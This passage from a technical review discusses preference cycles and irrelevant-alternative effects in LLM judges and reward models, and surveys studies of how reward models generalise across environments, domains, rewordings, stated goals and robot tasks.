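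Many of these cycles are probably noise. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three chatbots were about equally good, which is when small errors matter most. Xu and colleagues found no cycles once they averaged over instructions. When they ranked chatbots by comparing each with one fixed chatbot, the ranking depended on which one they used. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, so giving each chatbot a single score worked well for the overall ranking.

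Gupta and Kumar also call the cycles sparse noise, because removing them didn't make the judges' rankings agree better with people's. This test was weak because it covered only eight summarising systems. With so few, swapping one pair changes the measure of agreement by 0.07, and the methods mostly differed by zero or one swap.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a stricter test. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single ranking with independent noise implies that it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The paper reports significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, which no such ranking could explain. As its title indicates, several rankings together predict the choices better. A mix of rankings is much like a mix of annotators, so this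 result doesn't require one option to change the appeal of another.

Counting cycles can miss preferences that no set of single-answer scores can reproduce. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a way to split comparisons into a part that such scores can explain and a cyclic part. Suppose the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. There is no cycle, because A is favored over B and C, and B is favored over C. But if each answer had a single score, the log odds for A over C would be 1 + 1 = 2. The difference of 1.5 is spread evenly over the three comparisons, giving each a cyclic part of 0.5.

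### Adding another option

Few experiments vary the set of answers a judge is given. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, two Llama 3 models ranked three answers to the same prompt, first A, B and C, then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When the replaced answer came first in the list instead of last, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. The paper doesn't report how often the order of A and B would reverse for reasons unrelated to the third answer, so some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

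Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a much more careful test, but the task was classifying short texts instead of judging answers. They studied Jev, one of the typed decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' comparison. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the most tempting wrong one. They measured the log odds of A over B with and without a third label, varied the order of the labels, and repeated the calls so that they could subtract Jev's random variation.

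Every kind of added label changed the odds, typically by 0.20 to 0.52 in log odds, even though some of the labels received at most 0.1% of the probability. An average shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. A label similar to B took probability from B, which is a similarity effect, and there was no sign of an attraction effect. Adding one label changed Jev's top choice in only 5% to 6% of banking questions, or 15% if the label was a paraphrase of B.

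The paraphrase corresponds to the red bus in this experiment. Adding it lowered the correct label's share in Jev only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas IIA predicts a fall to about 49%. In Kev-4B, which scores each label separately, the odds between A and B hardly moved and the paraphrase took probability from the correct label, much as IIA predicts. Jev's interaction was therefore an improvement here. The typical shift from a paraphrase was similar in all three datasets, at 0.52 for banking questions, 0.43 for requests to an assistant and 0.56 for news topics. This is some evidence that an interaction can recur across tasks, although Rajput and colleagues measured it separately in each.

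Language models that choose for themselves may also respond to decoys. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, tested four models for eight biases and found six of them prevalent, including the decoy effect. But a decoy phone could be priced at $600 when the other phones cost $800 or $900, so some decoys had a real advantage.

### Protection from bias or loss of real preferences

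When a reward model scores answers singly, neither their order nor an extra answer can affect a score while the model is in use. Rajput and colleagues nearly achieved this with Jev by asking it a separate yes/no question about each label. Adding labels then hardly changed the relative scores. But ignoring interactions discarded useful information in this task. Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often with the separate questions, and Kev-4B lost more accuracy than Jev as the list grew to 255 labels.

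The protection from single scoring doesn't extend to training. In the Oppenheimer experiment, the reward model couldn't represent an interaction, so the interaction in the data distorted its scores. Single scoring also doesn't remove biases towards features of an answer. Lukassen and colleagues note that reward models, like AI judges, favour longer answers.

Keeping interactions is harder to justify for open-ended answers. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents a method that treats cycles mainly as random errors, but notes that some may be legitimate, such as when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. Rajput and colleagues could check whether the interactions helped because each text in their task had a correct label. Two good essays have no such label, and none of these experiments compared how a judge responded to a third answer with how people responded to the same answers.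 A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts could therefore learn an interaction that its users don't share.

Rajput and colleagues recommend using the whole list to pick an answer, and asking separate questions to get scores that can be compared across lists. A developer who accepts only answers above a certain probability should set that threshold again whenever the list of options changes.

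## How reward models perform on new tasks, domains and goals

Researchers have tested many reward models on tasks, domains, wordings and goals absent from their training data. They usually measure how often a model ranks answers correctly, or how closely its scores track the true values. Nobody seems to have isolated whether an interaction between options transfers, because none of these tests compares the odds of choosing one answer over another with and without a third answer available, in both the training setting and the new one. A model may therefore lose accuracy in the new setting because of main effects alone, or stay accurate despite having learned an interaction that no longer holds.

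### From household chores to online shopping

In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied reward models for agents (programs that act step by step towards a goal). The reward model estimates how close the agent is to finishing from the goal and a record of the agent's actions and observations. The tasks came from five text environments: household chores (AlfWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), stacking blocks (BlocksWorld) and adventure games (TextWorld).

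The researchers generated about 350,000 attempts at such tasks for training and kept 2,454 others for testing. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on one environment at a time and tested it on all five. If ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true rewards, their measure of error is

error = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

A perfect model has an error of 0, and predictions unrelated to the truth have an error of 0.71.

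| Trained on | Error in the same environment | Average error in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| WebShop | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| BlocksWorld | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| TextWorld | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Shen and colleagues report that error rose by an average of 138% in unseen environments. The percentage depends on the averaging method, since the mean error rose from 0.29 in the training environments to 0.60 in unseen ones, an increase of about 109%. Either way the loss is severe, because those errors correspond to correlations of about 0.83 and 0.28. A naive baseline that assumes steady progress had an error of 0.54, so the transferred models were usually worse than the baseline. A model of the same size trained on all five environments had an average error of 0.28, which suggests that the single-environment models were limited by their training data rather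 than their size.

Their alternative, StateFactory, needs no training on these tasks. A language model turns the goal and each observation into lists of objects with attributes. For each object in the goal, StateFactory finds the best match in the current state, scoring each match by multiplying the similarity of the names by the average similarity of the attributes. The reward is the average of the best scores over the goal's objects. Suppose the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet, and the text similarity between "hot" and "cold" is 0.2. The reward for a cold mug in the cabinet is then 1 × (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and heating the mug raises it to 1.

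StateFactory's average error was 0.30, almost as low as that of the model trained on all five environments. The error rose to 0.57 when the researchers compared raw observations with the goal instead of first splitting the text into objects and attributes. But much of StateFactory's advantage over the transferred models may come from its far larger language model, which has 20 billion parameters. When the researchers simply asked that model to rate the agent's progress, its error was 0.32, and it did better than StateFactory in BlocksWorld and TextWorld.

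An agent that used StateFactory's rewards to rank its possible next actions completed 56% of the household tasks, compared with 34% without them.

Both the trained models and StateFactory score one situation at a time, so neither can represent an interaction between options. The doubling of the error is therefore a failure of main effects. StateFactory multiplies names by attributes, but these are features of a single option, so its score still doesn't depend on the alternatives.

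### Outside mathematics, code and safety

A generative reward model writes a critique of the answers before it gives a verdict. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 74,000 pairs of answers about mathematics, code and safety. The usual method pools all the data and rewards the model for correct verdicts. RM-OPD instead trains a specialist for each domain first. A single student model then writes its own critiques, and the specialist for the relevant domain guides it word by word.

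They tested both methods on kinds of question that the training data did not cover. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Test | Pooled training | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 58.1 | 61.0 |
| Creative writing, best of several answers | 47.0 | 52.3 |
| Professional content, best of several answers | 46.0 | 52.7 |
| Creative writing, pairs | 67.7 | 65.0 |

Before this training, the base model scored 59.4% on the chat questions. RM-OPD raised that score by 1.6 points, and pooled training lowered it by 1.3 points. On the same benchmark, RM-OPD added 8.8 points in the three domains it was trained for, so most of its improvement did not carry over to chat.

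Pooled training did better on pairs of creative texts but worse when the task was to find the best of several. A difference in how errors are spread across prompts could explain this more simply than an interaction in which extra texts change the comparison between two of them. Suppose each prompt has one good text and three bad ones, and a judge compares the good text with each bad one. One judge gets all three comparisons wrong in 30% of prompts and none wrong in the rest, so it judges 70% of pairs correctly and finds the best text in 70% of prompts. Another gets one comparison wrong in 75% of prompts and none wrong in the rest, so it judges 75% of pairs correctly but finds the best text in only 25% of prompts.

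Training a model in one domain can also make it less accurate in another. Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code from 86.8% to 91.6% but lowered it on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. One plausible reason is that carefully checking each step helps with both mathematics and code, whereas safety questions depend on what the user intends.

### Four answers instead of two

Most earlier benchmarks for reward models tested whether a model could pick the better of two answers. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, mostly gives a model one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. It has 1,865 prompts across six domains, and most of the prompts come from real users and are new to benchmarks. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

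The new format alone could explain much of that drop. A model that scores the right answer above any single wrong answer 90% of the time will score it above all three wrong answers 73% of the time if its errors are independent. Its score would fall by 17 points even though its comparisons were as accurate as before. A large drop between these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model performs badly on new prompts, and no evidence of an interaction.

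Accuracy also varies between domains. The top model in the 2025 results, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers but 66% at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on using the letter u. Accuracy in each domain also depends on the training data. One collection of preferences helped most with safety and off-topic answers, and another with factual accuracy.

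One domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones. This check is useful because several equally good answers in the training data distorted the scores in the Oppenheimer example from the previous section. But Ties doesn't measure whether adding "green" to the list of answers changes the odds of "red" over a wrong answer.

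Malik and colleagues nearly ran such a test. They asked language models acting as judges either to pick the best of the four answers or to rate each one alone, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. If a judge ranks the same answers differently under the two methods, seeing the answers together may have affected its ranking, but the different instructions could also be the cause. The better score alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

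### The same meaning in other words

Rewording that preserves meaning should not change how a reward model ranks responses. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to questions from the original RewardBench. Some were mild, such as paraphrases, typing errors or extra spaces around punctuation. Others were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to each line of a correct program and "good" to each line of a wrong one.

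All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy when the benchmark was changed. In the original mathematics questions, every correct answer gave its result in a box and every wrong one gave it under a heading. Swapping these formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model had learned to favour the box, a main effect of a feature that happened to go with correct answers. The original benchmark was also a poor guide to which model was best, since the most accurate of the seven models that output scores lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

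Wu and colleagues then trained a more robust model on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers to open-ended questions. They added a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The table shows the accuracy of this model and of one trained without the penalty, before and after the changes.

| Questions | Standard model | Model with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
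| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy even for changes unlike paraphrasing. Part of this improvement arose only because the robust model started from lower accuracy and so had less to lose. Still, it was more accurate than the other model on the altered questions in every category except safety. When each model picked the best of 64 answers, a language model judge preferred the robust model's picks in up to 59% of cases.

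*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) rebuilt this benchmark and ran it on both Bradley-Terry and pairwise preference models. Even for the pairwise models, a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether rewording changed how the model judged each answer or how one answer affected its judgment of the other. A researcher could test for an interaction by rewording only a third answer and checking whether it still shifts the odds between the first two by the same amount.

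In other settings, rewording mattered much less. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) paraphrased answers to 300 clinical cases, and each of three reward scores changed by about one point on average. Larger changes in opposite directions could cancel out in that average, so rankings may still have changed.

### When a model trains on the reward

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark matters less than the quality of the answers it helps to produce. For best-of-N selection, benchmark accuracy is a good guide to that quality. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers picked from 16 candidates. This makes sense because both tasks involve choosing from a fixed set of answers.

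Reinforcement learning also causes a shift, because the language model's answers change as it learns and look less and less like the reward model's training data. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 50 to 68 led to results of similar quality. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model being trained, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score.

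*R-Align* (2026) describes two generative reward models that had similar benchmark scores but different effects on the language models trained with them. The reward rose steadily during training in both cases. One language model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the other's performance on those tests collapsed.

A language model can even turn out worse when trained with a more accurate judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. Both kinds were trained on pairs of human-written stories from Reddit. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight comparisons, the language model trained with the judge that answered at once wrote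 better stories, according to a larger reference judge.

Reasoning may not have caused that result, because the two kinds of judge also differed in their training method. The reference judge answered without reasoning first, so it may have favoured stories chosen by similar judges. A small follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. The experiment is therefore less convincing as evidence against reasoning than as evidence that a judge's accuracy on human stories doesn't determine how well it works for training.

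One response is to build better benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* tests how well models judge individual users' tastes, and reports that its scores correlate much more strongly than other benchmarks' scores with the results of best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. Another response is to look at which errors a model makes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors by their effect on training and argues that some help.

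None of these experiments can show whether an interaction failed. But the shift could make interactions more important. If training makes a model's answers more alike, a judge that reads several at once will get many near-duplicates, and similarity effects are strongest when options are alike.

### Telling the model what counts

Developers can give a reward model the user's goal as an extra input. The goal might be a single criterion, such as "prefer the shorter answer", or a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The model can then score the same answer differently for different users without retraining.

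A test of this ability needs examples where the better answer depends on the goal. In an earlier dataset, the answer that best met the stated criterion was usually the better answer anyway, so a model could do well without reading the criterion. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) solved this problem with over 20,000 examples arranged in pairs, which share a prompt and two answers but have contexts that call for opposite preferences. One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay might be better if the context calls for humour, and the other if it calls for strict structure. A model that ignores the context gets exactly one example in each pair right, so it scores 50%.

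GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, with instructions designed to make the preferred answer clear. The dataset is therefore a fair but easy test of whether a model uses the stated goal. A high score doesn't show that a model can handle vaguely stated goals.

In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a goal from the effect of its wording. Their model, trained on 35,612 comparisons, takes a rubric and two answers and does most of its reasoning in compressed numerical form instead of words. For each of 398 chat questions, they prepared three rubrics: the original, one that paraphrased a single criterion, and one that changed that criterion to favour a chosen answer.

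The paraphrase is a control, since any shift it causes comes from wording alone. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model's preferences depend on the criterion, and that its compressed reasoning carries information about the criterion. But a model can respond to a criterion without applying it correctly. On RewardBench 2, the larger version of the model scored 87.5% at spotting off-topic answers but only 43.4% at checking precise instructions.

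Both studies examine how a goal changes the preference between two answers. This is a change in main effects, as when the health goal moved people from burgers to salad. Researchers would have to add a third answer under each criterion to test whether a goal also changes an interaction, and nobody appears to have done this.

### Criteria that depend on the comparison

A rubric can also determine whether interactions are possible. The simplest kind adds up a fixed number of points for each criterion an answer meets. The total doesn't depend on other answers, and the points for one criterion don't depend on whether the answer meets the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses medical advice to illustrate a problem with scoring each criterion separately. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can add as many points as a reminder to drink water, which is much easier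 for a language model to learn in training. The clinical rewards also gave points for naming a specific condition or test without analysing it, and didn't deduct any for recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test.

Some newer reward models write a new rubric for each comparison. *RightDiff* (2026) lists the differences between two answers, derives criteria from them, and judges both answers on each criterion. It weights the verdicts, so one central criterion can outweigh several minor ones. *CriterAlign* (2026) does something similar for code, using the two programs and evidence from running them. If the programs tie on a criterion, it splits the criterion into finer ones. It also discards verdicts that change when the order of the programs is reversed.

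With such a rubric, the importance of a quality depends on which responses are compared. If responses A and B are equally accurate but differ in length, the rubric will cover length and may leave out accuracy. If A is instead compared with C, which is as long as A but contains an error, the rubric will cover accuracy. The model's judgment of A can therefore change with the other response, which could produce cycles. But as in any pairwise model, this dependence isn't a preference interaction.

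A developer could go further and derive a single rubric from all the answers on the list. Adding C could then change the criteria for comparing A with B, as the expensive restaurant changed the importance of speed and wine. This design might help with transfer because the model would learn a procedure for deriving criteria rather than a fixed set of criteria, so the criteria could change with the task. No experiment has yet shown that the resulting interactions would match those in users' own preferences.

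### Opening and closing a drawer

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to score a robot's progress from two camera images and a written instruction. The training data covered 770 recorded attempts at 24 tasks, which included opening a drawer but not the reverse goal of closing one.

When the researchers paraphrased the instructions for familiar tasks, the share of image pairs that the model ranked correctly fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The model had seen several phrasings of each instruction in training, which probably helped. When the researchers asked it to judge drawer closing, the share fell from 93% to 51%, close to chance.

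The model had probably learned more than this suggests. Krack and colleagues attribute this result to the true rewards for closing the drawer, which were mostly either zero or one, while the model's scores changed gradually. In random attempts, the true reward stayed near zero, so there were few real differences to rank. On attempts by a skilled controller, the rank correlation between predicted and true rewards fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. A model that had only learned to reward an open drawer would have ranked these attempts in nearly reverse order, with a correlation close to −1. The model's training included closing doors and windows, so it may have combined what it learned about closing with what it learned about drawers.

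The result also shows the need to break down a drop in accuracy before drawing conclusions from it, because the overall figure here made a partial success look like a complete failure.

### New objects for the same purpose

A robot that watches someone put a paintbrush in a bag may learn to pack paintbrushes, even though the person wanted art supplies. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem by inferring the person's intent and using it to interpret objects the robot has never seen.

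In this method, the robot first learns an ordinary reward function from demonstrations. A language model then compares the demonstrations with other ways of moving in the same scene and describes the intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the reward function stays the same, and the language model decides whether the object serves that intent. If it does, the robot treats it as the corresponding object from training. If not, the robot treats it as a distraction. The robot therefore treats modelling clay as a paintbrush but a toothbrush as a distraction, although the toothbrush is closer to a paintbrush in name and shape.

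Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They measured how often the reward function ranked two movements in the same order as the person would. GIFT beat the best alternative by about 20% when the robot had to pack a bag or fill a drawer, and by about 7% when it had to carry a mug past electronics or sweep paper away from a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by using a language model that was not given the intent. Without the intent, the language model often failed to recognise relevant objects, which suggests that stating the intent helped. GIFT also made sensible choices on a real robot arm.

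In these results, the objects were new but the goal stayed the same between training and use. In two of the tasks, the researchers tried two different intents, such as packing art supplies or reading material, but GIFT inferred each intent from demonstrations of that intent. The method also relies on accurate object descriptions, and the language model sometimes describes the intent too broadly or too narrowly.

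GIFT's reward function scores each movement as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the robot's hand and an object. Like other models that score each option separately, GIFT can't learn or transfer a preference interaction. Its matching step might still help a model that can. In the cinema example, the customer's goal determined whether the medium popcorn was a decoy. Such a model could use the customer's intent to determine which options dominate others, then apply an attraction effect learned from different products. If it inferred the wrong intent, it would raise the score of the wrong option.
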